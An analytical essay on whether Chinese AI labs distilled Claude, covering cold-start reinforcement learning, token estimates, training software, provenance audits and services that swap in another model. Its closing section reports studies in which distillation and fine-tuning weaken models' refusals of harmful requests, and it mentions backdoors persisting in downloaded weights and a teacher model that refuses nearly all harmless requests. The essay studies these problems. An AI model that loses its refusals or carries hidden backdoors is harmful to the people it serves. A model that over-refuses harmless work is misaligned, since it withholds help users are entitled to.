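A watermark or a loss test might one day prove that Z.ai trained on Claude's outputs, but it wouldn't show how much GLM-5.2 gained from them. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese labs' work. Some people who train models think distillation mainly gets a reasoning model started, and that RL then produces most of its ability. The published experiments fit this view better, though they also suggest that a good start helps a lot.

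### Why a model may need a few borrowed successes

When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, one explanation of its progress relied on the cold start problem, which is that reinforcement learning (RL) can't improve a model on a task it always fails. Training on a stronger model's solutions teaches the student enough to succeed occasionally, and RL then improves it using only its own attempts.

If a model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{64}$:

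| Success rate | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 100 |
| 1 in 20 | 96% | 20 |

If a student model succeeds once in every 10,000 attempts, a lab would need about 10 million attempts to find one success on each of 1,000 tasks. For comparison, Thinking Machines used just over 30 million attempts for all the RL on its Inkling model. If solutions borrowed from a teacher raise the student's success rate to 1 in 20, the lab needs only about 20,000 attempts.

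In practice, labs want more than one success. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), named after the model it covers, describes a stricter filter. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the developers dropped the problem if fewer than 5% succeeded. Otherwise they collected 128 attempts and kept the problem only if between 10% and 80% were right. A problem the model solves 1 time in 20 would produce about 6 successes in 128, so Microsoft would usually drop it as too hard.

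### Who gets the credit

Suppose training on a teacher's solutions raises a student model's success rate on a type of task from almost zero to 5%, and RL then raises it to 80%. RL added 75 of the 80 percentage points, but without the teacher's solutions it would have had almost no successful attempts to reinforce. People can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether distillation is the "core" of a lab's work. It would be more useful to know what resources the lab would have needed to reach 5% some other way.

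Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks the lab would manage without a teacher. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. The lab could have its own model attempt tasks many times, fine-tune it on the correct attempts and repeat. Beren admits that this wastes some computing. At 1 success in 10,000 attempts it would waste a great deal, so the lab would probably start with easier tasks. It could also pay experts for worked solutions, as American labs do through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Beren expects that Chinese labs could hire experts at home, and thinks they distil because it is much cheaper.

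DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that a model can learn to reason through RL alone. MAI-Thinking-1 is a more recent and much stronger example. Microsoft AI says that it used no third-party distillation and that the model had never seen a reasoning trace when RL began. Beren is moderately sceptical, because reasoning traces are now widespread on the internet. Microsoft tried to remove AI-written text from its data, but some may remain.

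The next table compares MAI-Thinking-1 with models whose developers used other models' outputs or are accused of doing so. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Microsoft reported the results in the first row, and Thinking Machines reported the rest.

| Model | Outputs from other developers' models | SWE-Bench Pro | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | None, according to Microsoft | 52.8% | 94.5% |
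| Inkling | From open models, at the start of fine-tuning | 54.3% | 97.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Developer accused of unauthorised distillation | 58.6% | 96.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Developer accused of unauthorised distillation | 62.1% | 99.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not known | 80.0% | 99.9% |

The developers tested their models differently, so small gaps in scores mean little. GLM-5.2's lead of about 9 points over MAI-Thinking-1 in coding could come from distillation, but it could also come from better training tasks or more experience, since MAI-Thinking-1 was Microsoft's first reasoning model. Either way, a lab can get fairly close to the accused labs' models without a rival's reasoning traces, though it may need a lot of computing power. Microsoft trained its base model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which Chinese labs can't legally buy.

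A teacher's solutions probably matter most when a lab enters a new field. Lambert's example in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A Chinese lab could collect a frontier model's answers to similar problems and use them for a first round of SFT. Lambert says the lab would still need a great deal of filtering, further SFT and RL to produce a model as good as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

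A lab also needs to distill a rival's model only once. Microsoft fine-tuned newer base models on successful traces from its own RL runs, so each one started with what the last had learned. A lab that began with Claude's traces could do the same, which supports Wildeford's argument that distillation gives a lab a better starting point for its later models. It also means cutting off access now wouldn't take away what the lab has already gained.

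### Help with the tasks themselves

Beren says the usual bottleneck in RL is building varied tasks and reliable ways to score them. Microsoft, for example, started with 4.87 million software changes linked to reported problems, and only 265,617 of them became working tasks that passed its checks.

The accused labs apparently got help with that bottleneck too, which weakens Beren's case a little. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop RL environments and that Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. Such help could be more useful than many reasoning traces, even where it doesn't count as distillation.

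Lambert is more doubtful about using Claude to grade a student's attempts during RL. He says that grading by models is messy, that Fable would be too expensive for it, and that the numbers Anthropic reported were very small. The numbers may no longer be small for Zhipu, which Anthropic says also used Claude to judge model outputs, but Anthropic doesn't give a separate count for grading.

### What students learn from a teacher's text

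Early experiments made distillation from commercial models look superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The students copied ChatGPT's style convincingly but closed little of the gap in ability on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues greatly improved a Qwen model's reasoning by fine-tuning it on about 1,000 worked solutions, or reasoning traces. That is too few to teach a model much mathematics, so it must already have known most of what it needed, and the fine-tuning taught it to use that knowledge.

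DeepSeek's distilled models also show how much ability depends on the student model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares four Qwen models distilled from R1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
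| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Among students of the same teacher, the largest solved two and a half times as many AIME problems as the smallest. It also easily beat a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with RL alone, but R1-Zero, which is far larger and had no teacher, outscored both. The advantage of distillation for small models may therefore not extend to models as large as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

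Distillation passes on some abilities more easily than others. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that in the later part of base-model training, distillation made a small OLMo student better at reasoning but worse at recalling facts than ordinary training on text did. One teacher was the same size as the student and much better at reasoning, but no better at recalling facts, so the student had little except reasoning to learn from it. If this holds for larger models, a lab that distils Claude still has to get most of its model's factual knowledge from its own training data.

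Stronger teachers often don't produce better students. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion weights often produced worse students than the smaller QwQ-32B. Teachers from unfamiliar model families also tended to do badly, perhaps because their reasoning was harder for students to learn. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to improve their SFT data by switching to the strongest models as teachers.

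Claude may be easier to replace as a teacher than the distillation accusations imply. Thinking Machines began Inkling's fine-tuning with text from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and says this took a small fraction of the computing. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's outputs, however, Inkling may have benefited from Claude indirectly.

Student models still benefit from their teacher after RL. Meta trained Muse Glimmer by on-policy distillation from a larger Meta model before RL. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that this step consistently gave better results after RL than going straight from SFT to RL. The tiny students in Javaheri and colleagues' experiment also kept their lead over a model trained with RL alone.

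A student can also outperform its teacher. In April, a White House memorandum said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's skill at cybersecurity. When a student outperforms its teacher, at least some of the difference must come from its own training or from another source.

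The best evidence for the accusers may be a measurement Microsoft made on its own models. About a million reasoning traces were enough for a model that had not yet been through RL to match the model that wrote them. Larger sets added little and left the student less room to explore when RL resumed. By Anthropic's count, Zhipu used nearly a million exchanges in ten days to clean up Claude's traces. But Microsoft's teacher and student were closely related, and the student learned from complete traces, so a rival lab would probably need more data or gain less from it.

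Anthropic says its own tests produced large gains from fewer exchanges, but this claim is harder to use. The labs' totals range from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't say which total it is comparing against, how large the student model was or how much it improved. Anthropic could publish those figures without revealing anything about its customers.

Researchers can also try to trace which parts of a single answer come from the teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how likely the teacher, the original student and the distilled model are to produce each step of the distilled model's reasoning. Some steps come mainly from the teacher, some from the student, and others were already likely in both. Applying this to Qwen would require Claude's probabilities, which Anthropic has, and a copy of Qwen from before the distillation, which Alibaba would have.

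### How much text the labs collected

Anthropic counts exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens, so the next table converts exchanges to tokens at an assumed 5,000 tokens each. It compares the results with the 28.5 trillion tokens that Z.ai used to train the base model of *GLM-5*. The figures for R1 and Olmo 3 are published estimates of the text used to train students, included for scale.

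| Source of text | Exchanges | Tokens | Compared with GLM-5's base training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.003% |
| Distilling R1 | | about 4 billion | 0.01% |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 0.06% |
| SFT data for Olmo 3 | | 20 billion | 0.07% |
| DeepSeek, July | 12.1 million | 60.5 billion | 0.2% |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 115 billion | 0.4% |
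| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 755 billion | 2.6% |

The estimate for R1 comes from Epoch AI. The Olmo 3 figure comes from Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That would put Alibaba's total at 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But a coding agent resends much of the same text with every request, so the amount of new text could be far smaller.

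Even Alibaba's total is small compared with the text used to train a base model, but it could still matter, because the 4 billion tokens used to distil R1 were enough to transform the Qwen models trained on them. Labs also train on traces near the end, when they have a large effect on how a model behaves. Beyond a certain point, though, more text adds little. If Microsoft's result applies here, Alibaba collected far more than would be useful for one model's SFT. It may have discarded most of the exchanges or used them for several models.

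In February, Interconnects said that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much for its next model, but that the larger amounts collected by Moonshot and MiniMax could bring a meaningful improvement. The assessment of DeepSeek seems reasonable, since it had split its exchanges between reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions. That assessment doesn't apply to the July campaign, which was about 80 times as large as DeepSeek's.

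Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a lab reach similar abilities with several times less computing, and that this narrows a tenfold disadvantage without closing it. The reduction can be much greater for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics. Epoch AI also reports that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy the results of American research.

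Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* is closer to the agencies' view and calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. It relies on Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026, which are good evidence that Chinese researchers want to distil frontier reasoning and know how to do it, but can't show how much Qwen or Kimi gained. A several-fold saving is large enough to justify Anthropic's phrase "in significant part". It doesn't make distillation the core of these labs' work, because they also design their own architectures, train their own base models and run RL on a large scale.

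### GLM-5.2's work logs

Maksym Andriushchenko, an AI safety researcher, looked for Claude's influence in GLM-5.2's public logs of its work on tasks and found them unlike Claude's. This is some evidence against heavy distillation from Claude, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally passes on a teacher's habits along with its abilities.

But RL can change those habits. During Inkling's RL, its reasoning became shorter and lost much of its grammar, although Thinking Machines hadn't rewarded either change. By the end, Inkling may have reasoned quite differently from the open models whose text it started with. Zhipu's alleged clean-up of the traces could also have removed some of Claude's habits before training began.

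*GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* reaches the opposite conclusion and says it would be very surprising if Z.ai had not distilled Claude Opus heavily. It notes that GLM-5.2 does worse on benchmarks that are harder to train for, and that distilled models tend to generalise poorly. But a lab that trained its model to do well on popular benchmarks would get the same pattern without distillation.

The dates are also inconclusive. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, so much of the Zhipu traffic that Anthropic counted in June and July probably came too late to help train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5, which came out four days before GLM-5.2, likely had no effect on it. Z.ai could still have used older Claude models. The agencies also say that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and a model that learned mainly from GPT-5.5 wouldn't necessarily work like Claude.

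*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai hasn't disclosed the data and methods specific to GLM-5.2. If Z.ai used Claude's traces only for a cold start and then ran a long course of RL, those traces could have made the model's first successes possible even if the finished model works differently from Claude. Andriushchenko's finding is therefore better evidence against extensive copying late in training than against a cold start from Claude's traces. A checkpoint from after SFT but before RL would be a much better place to look for Claude's habits.

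## What an outsider can check when a training stack is published

Z.ai has released the finished weights of GLM-5.2 and slime, its RL software. Outsiders can use these to check a good deal about how Z.ai trains models, but very little about the data it used for GLM-5.2. A teacher model's influence would be easiest to find in a checkpoint from after SFT but before RL, which Z.ai hasn't released.

### How slime trains a model

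Zhu, Xie, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *slime*, say that their software is behind every main GLM release from 4.5 to 5.2. It trains a model in a loop:

1. A store called the data buffer supplies a batch of tasks.
2. One copy of the model attempts each task. For a coding task, it may work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run programs.
3. A scoring program gives each attempt a reward, for example by running tests on the code.
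4. The attempts and rewards go into the data buffer, and a second copy of the model trains on them.
5. slime sends the second copy's new weights to the first, and the next round begins.

The two copies run on different software, one built for writing text quickly and the other for training, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token, which can destabilize training. Z.ai describes its remedy in *GLM-5*, the technical report on the model that GLM-5.2 builds on. For each token, it divides the training copy's probability by the writing copy's and ignores the token if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. For example, if the training copy gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the writing copy gives it 0.10, the ratio is 3 and the token is ignored.

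Outsiders can test engineering claims such as one Z.ai makes about GLM-5. The model's attention mechanism picks out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and ignores the rest. Z.ai says reinforcement learning works only if the software that picks these tokens always makes the same choice given the same input, and that faster software without this guarantee ruined the model within a few steps. Anyone with enough chips could check this by training the published weights with both versions.

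### Merging the lab's own specialists

GLM-5 went through separate rounds of RL for reasoning, for work as an agent and for general conversation. Each round can damage skills learned in the one before. Z.ai repaired the damage at the end with on-policy distillation, using its own checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. The student answers a prompt from the RL tasks that one teacher was trained on, and that teacher grades the answer.

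In the reasoning stage, Z.ai needed 32 attempts at each problem so that it could compare them. In the distillation stage it needs only one, because the teacher model scores every token directly. This makes ComputeLeap's report that distillation for GLM-5.2 took two days quite believable. Z.ai reportedly merged more than ten models in that time, each trained for a particular kind of work.

A lab that distils its own specialists into one model isn't doing anything unauthorised at that step, but the specialists may have been trained on another lab's outputs. If Z.ai had first trained its coding specialist on Claude's reasoning traces, for example, the merged model would have learned from Claude indirectly.

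### An attempt to reproduce GLM-5.2 on paper

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2's specific data and methods as undisclosed, so an outsider trying to reproduce the model would have to fill many of the gaps with what Z.ai has said about GLM-5.

| What the stranger needs | Public? | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| Training software | Yes | slime |
| Base model | No | Only finished versions of GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
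| SFT data | No | Three broad categories for GLM-5: chat, reasoning, and coding and agent work |
| RL prompts and tasks | In part | Some of GLM-5's came from named public collections, others from outside vendors and Z.ai's own stock |
| Scoring rules | In part | A description of the kinds of scoring used for GLM-5 |
| Specialist teachers | No | None among the models Z.ai offers for download |
| Settings | In part | Some of GLM-5's, plus those in a public example for GLM-5.2 |
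| Computing power | Can be rented | The public example needs 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips |

The public example is *GLM-5.2 744B-A40B with 256xH100*, from THUDM, the Tsinghua University group that hosts slime's code. Its first step is to download the finished GLM-5.2. The next is to run RL on a public collection of maths problems, so someone who follows it will end up with GLM-5.2 plus some extra maths training. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2* describes separate software that does much the same with the same family of problems. A company could use either document to adapt the model, but not to recreate it.

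The base model is the most expensive missing piece to reproduce. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. GLM-5 uses 40 billion weights at a time and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 256 of them would take a little over two years. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $12 million, before any supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

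An outsider who retrained the model using everything in the table still wouldn't get the same weights, because RL depends on attempts that the model samples at random. They would have to compare the two models' scores and behavior instead. A close match would show that the published method works, but it would be weaker evidence that Z.ai had used the same data, since different examples can lead to similar scores.

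### The same code with Claude's transcripts

In THUDM's example, one line of the script specifies the file from which slime reads the maths problems. A lab could put other problems in a file of the same format, change the file name in that line and run the script. Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and material like that would fit that format.

A lab would use reasoning traces in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which slime also handles. An early version of THUDM's documentation includes an example that fine-tunes a small Qwen model on OpenHermes-2.5, a public dataset generated mostly by OpenAI's GPT-4. The example shows that slime's SFT code runs on another company's outputs, and Claude transcripts saved in the same format would need no change to the training code. Many developers have used OpenHermes-2.5, so the example isn't evidence about how Z.ai trained GLM-5.2.

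slime also lets developers add their own functions for producing attempts and scoring them, without altering the core software. Z.ai could keep such a function private. It could even send each attempt to Claude for a grade, and a reader of the public code would learn only that slime accepts scoring functions. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in slime has therefore learned almost nothing about Z.ai's teachers.

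In its published account of GLM-5's maths and science RL, Z.ai says it kept problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Using these closed American models to choose training problems isn't distillation unless Z.ai also trained on their answers, and Z.ai doesn't say in that passage that it did. It may still have broken OpenAI's terms, which forbid using outputs to develop competing models.

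### What Olmo 3's published data reveals

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, publishes far more about its Olmo 3 models. Anyone can search the training data for another model's text, and the accompanying papers and dataset pages list many of the models used to generate or filter the data.

Tracing those models is still hard work. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, a system that uses Anthropic's coding agent to do the search. ModSleuth reads a model's official papers, dataset pages and code, and lists every model and dataset they mention. It works out which names refer to the same thing, records each dependency with the passage that supports it, and then repeats the process for each model and dataset it has found. The researchers wanted to test it against lists made by hand, but many hours of work on a single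 model didn't produce anything close to a complete list, so they counted the dependencies that could be confirmed.

ModSleuth counts a model as a direct dependency if it writes, rewrites or filters training data, and as an indirect one if it only influences the developers' decisions, for example through its use in an evaluation. By this definition, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro would be direct dependencies of GLM-5.

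The researchers tried it on four unusually well-documented releases and confirmed 1,060 dependencies, compared with 314 for the best general-purpose AI system they gave the same job. Some chains were eight steps long. A wider count, which adds what ModSleuth learned while investigating related models, reached 1,654. This table shows how many of those connected each release to other models:

| Release | Developer | Links to the developer's own models | Links to other organisations' models |
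|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 13 | 90 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 40 | 277 |
| DR Tulu | Ai2 | 2 | 17 |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 3 | 17 |

A link is one role in the process, so a single model can account for several links. Only 28 of the 1,654 links were cases where a model's weights came from another model, so a test for copied weights could find at most those 28. Another 350 were operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it.

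DR Tulu, which Ai2 built for research tasks, is the most relevant example. The main text of its paper says that OpenAI's models generated the training data. The appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, an Ai2 tool that answers scientific questions, and ScholarQA's code uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default. Unless somebody changed the default, Claude wrote some of the text that DR Tulu learned from. This doesn't mean Ai2 broke Anthropic's terms, since it may have had permission. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Ai2, so they had little reason to look for embarrassing facts about it.

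Ai2 was careful elsewhere, rebuilding three data-processing recipes with Qwen models, whose licences are more permissive than Llama's, and filtering another dataset to remove reasoning samples that involved Llama. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that some of the dependencies they found were unknown to the models' own developers. A lab that leaves Claude out of its documentation may therefore be hiding its use of Claude, or may not know that its model depends on it. The bill of materials that the House chairmen want would also miss such dependencies unless it listed the models used to make each dataset as well as the dataset's name.

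ModSleuth can count only the links to outside models that developers have written down somewhere, and both the system and the check on its results rely on Claude, so they may share blind spots. The bigger danger is that buyers could take a low count as a sign of independence and so favour labs that disclose less. Olmo 3 has 90 known links because Ai2 publishes so much. GLM-5.2 would probably show far fewer because its developer has published less.

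### Using earlier checkpoints as a reference

Publishing several generations of a model also helps outsiders test for distillation. The detection method of Rawat and colleagues measures how much better a suspect model predicts a teacher's text than an earlier relative does, so it needs a relative that had less exposure to the teacher. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai's download page, offers three generations. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, may be an even better subject for the test. According to Baseten, an American company that hosts AI models, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved through further training. Much of the Zhipu traffic that Anthropic counted in June and July came too late for GLM-5.2 but could have been used to train GLM-5.3.

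The choice of reference affects what an investigator can see. Suppose the three models had these losses on Claude's reasoning text (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Loss on Claude's text |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.80 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 |

GLM-5.3's score on Claude's text is 0.22 better than GLM-5's but only 0.02 better than GLM-5.2's. If scores on text from other teachers showed no similar improvement, the most likely explanation would be that Z.ai used Claude's text between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, and that GLM-5.3 inherited the effect. An investigator with only one earlier checkpoint could easily miss this, because GLM-5.3 shows little sign of distillation when compared with GLM-5.2 alone.

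The method did badly without full reasoning traces, and only Anthropic has Claude's. Rawat and colleagues also designed their trials around students that had a single teacher and finished training with SFT, whereas GLM-5 went through several rounds of RL and then learned from several teachers at once. Fully open models could help with this second problem. Ai2 has published checkpoints from different stages of Olmo 3's training and named many of the models that supplied data. Researchers could check whether the method detects Qwen's influence at the stages where Ai2 used Qwen, and whether it still does after RL.

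### Proving what went into a model

A lab could publish a clean dataset and train on something else. To guard against this, two research proposals would have the lab keep records that someone else can test. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021, mainly to let a developer show that it had done the work of training a model. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023, to show which data a model had learned from.

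Both use a similar procedure. During training, the lab regularly saves a checkpoint, along with the exact data and settings used to get from one checkpoint to the next. It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each record at the time, so that it can't change the record later without being noticed. A verifier later picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the saved checkpoint, and checks whether the result is close to the lab's next checkpoint. If the lab secretly added Claude's traces in that interval, the two shouldn't match.

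The verifier can also check for memorization. A model usually predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it hasn't seen. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data the lab declared for the training interval just before it, the lab may not have used that data.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so verifiers would normally sample. If the lab used secret data in $c$ intervals and the verifier repeats a random fraction $f$ of them all, the chance of hitting at least one is about $1-(1-f)^c$:

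| Share of training repeated | Secret data in 1 interval | Secret data in 10 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% |

In a dispute about distillation, the verifier could do much better by concentrating on SFT, where a rival's traces are most likely to enter. If GLM-5.2's SFT used 20 billion tokens, about the amount estimated for Olmo 3, repeating all of it would take 256 H100s roughly 13 hours and cost about $8,000 on the same assumptions as before. Long examples train less efficiently, but even ten times that cost would be small compared with the sums at stake. Storage is a bigger problem. A thousand copies of GLM-5.2's 1.51-terabyte weights would take up 1.5 petabytes and cost about $30,000 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. The verifier would also need the training software's internal state, which can be several times larger than the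 weights.

The known weaknesses are more serious than the cost. Different chips add up numbers in slightly different orders, so repeating the training never exactly reproduces the saved checkpoint, and the verifier has to allow some error. Researchers have shown that a cheat can exploit this allowance to produce records that pass the check without doing the training they describe. A small amount of undeclared data may also change the weights too little for the verifier to notice. This matters for distillation because about a thousand good reasoning traces greatly improved a Qwen model in the s1 experiment.

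Reinforcement learning makes the training records harder to check. The lab would have to save every attempt the model made and every score, and if an outside model did the scoring, the verifier would need access to the same version of it. For GLM-5.2, the audit would also have to cover each specialist teacher.

Even a perfect proof that Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on a particular file would not establish who wrote the file. If Z.ai had another model paraphrase Claude's traces and declared the result as its own synthetic data, the proof would pass. The verifier would still have to read the data and run the tests for copied text on it. The proof would be worth having because checking the training data is probably much easier than looking for faint signs of copying in a finished model.

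No leading developer is known to have published such a proof for a released model, and a lab that didn't keep the records can't easily produce one afterwards. Z.ai and Moonshot are unlikely to hand their training data to an American auditor, but they might accept a neutral one under a confidentiality agreement. American labs could give a neutral auditor access to their own training data on the same terms.

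### Which model is answering

Someone who downloads Kimi's published weights and runs them knows that the answers come from Kimi. Customers of Moonshot's own service had no such assurance if, as Anthropic says, Moonshot secretly relayed some of their requests to Claude, mostly to the Opus models.

Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar to selected customers. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of certain coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, tagged the customers using them and relayed requests from some of those customers to Claude Opus. Anthropic doesn't say how many. The people affected apparently included an employee of a Chinese technology company, who uploaded the specifications and strategy of its flagship AI programme, and engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. An IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency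 exposed live database passwords. If this is right, DeepSeek sent Anthropic data from customers who had picked a Chinese model partly to keep that data away from American companies.

Outsiders can use the published weights to check whether a service is substituting replies from another model. A tester can send a prompt to Moonshot's Kimi service, then use a downloaded copy of the same model to calculate how likely that model was to write the reply. Replies that came from Claude should, on average, score as less likely than Kimi's own, and the difference would become clear over enough text. Customers of a closed model can't run this test because they have no copy of the model.

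The test works only if the lab diverts some of the tester's requests. If a service diverted 1% of requests at random, a tester who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of catching at least one diversion. A tester who used an ordinary chat window might never catch DeepSeek, because the tagging Anthropic describes applied to people using coding tools. Testers would need to send realistic work through the tools customers use.

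Substitution can also affect benchmarks, because an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service could be scoring another model's answers. The evaluator can rule this out by repeating the test on the downloaded weights. Anthropic doesn't allege that Moonshot or DeepSeek relayed evaluators' requests.

If customers run the weights on hardware they control, the developer can't swap the model or pass their prompts to Claude. This would also have prevented what Anthropic says Xiaomi did, which was to answer customers with its own model and later replay their conversations to Claude to make training data. Comparing answers wouldn't have revealed the replay, because the customers did get Xiaomi's model. A company that rents Kimi from a cloud provider has to trust the provider not to swap the model or pass on its prompts.

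Self-hosting a model doesn't change how it was trained. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs, every downloaded copy reflects that training, and every copy also contains any backdoor in the original. A coding agent built on the model can still send data out through tools such as web search, so a company with secrets to protect also has to restrict the agent's network access.

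## Whether a model's origin tells us how it behaves

A company that runs Kimi on its own computers has to decide how far to trust it. Knowing that Moonshot had distilled Claude would be of limited help, because student models pick up some of a teacher's habits and miss others, and experiments haven't found a consistent pattern in which ones they keep. The developer's later choices often affect the model's behaviour more.

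### Safeguards after distillation

Anthropic says its safeguards "do not transfer" to distilled models, but has published no experiment that shows this. A lab that trains on Claude's answers doesn't get Anthropic's separate classifiers. But those answers can include refusals of dangerous requests, so a model trained on them could learn to refuse too.

Further training can also weaken a student's existing refusals, even if the new data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into three small ones from the same families, which initially refused most dangerous requests. They used a public set of ordinary instructions and formatted the training text either as plain text or as a chat with the usual speaker markers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the small models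 on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests on the benchmark where distillation weakened its refusals most.

| Student | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

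Gemma and Qwen lost about as many refusals without a teacher as with one, so most of the damage to them came from further training in the chat format. Only Llama did clearly worse with distillation. Training on plain text preserved refusals better, but the students improved much less at following instructions, so a lab has a reason to choose the chat format even though it is riskier.

Moonshot and Z.ai, which have been accused of distillation, train their own base models. These models refuse few requests to begin with, so the labs have to add safety training whether or not they distil anything.

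DeepSeek's six small models distilled from R1 are a more realistic test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares each with an Alibaba or Meta model of the same size. The researchers, who work at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, used a Chinese benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise risky content and how it responds to risky questions.

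| Model pair | Recognised risky content: original | Distilled | Harmful answers: original | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 51.5% | 54.4% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% | 66.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% | 81.9% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% | 82.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% | 82.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

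Four of the six distilled models were worse at recognising risky content, but four gave harmful answers less often. The comparison is a little unfair to distillation, because Zhang and colleagues compared the distilled models with versions that Alibaba and Meta had already trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek lists the plain base versions as the starting points for five of its six models, so those five had no such training to lose. The sixth, the largest Llama, did start from an instruction-trained version. It became about 5 points worse at recognising risks and gave half as many harmful answers.

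Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned all six models, and R1 itself, on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples. Accuracy at recognising risks rose by an average of 10.7 points and the refusal rate by 18.4 points, with no notable loss of reasoning ability. Much of the models' weakness was therefore DeepSeek's choice, since it could have done similar fine-tuning before releasing them.

Training a model on a teacher's safe answers doesn't always make it safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on R1's safe responses still produced harmful ones, because the reasoning that accompanied R1's responses often showed little awareness of danger. Removing every example with risky reasoning would have left only 6.6% of the data. A lab can do better by designing the teacher specifically to teach safety. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher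 refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student learned its safety behaviour without becoming overcautious in the same way.

Some inherited refusals may also be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a small Llama model distilled from R1 and found that, on some prompts, the first sentence of its reasoning determined whether it refused. The outcome emerged more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Distillation could explain this difference, but the two models differ in many other ways.

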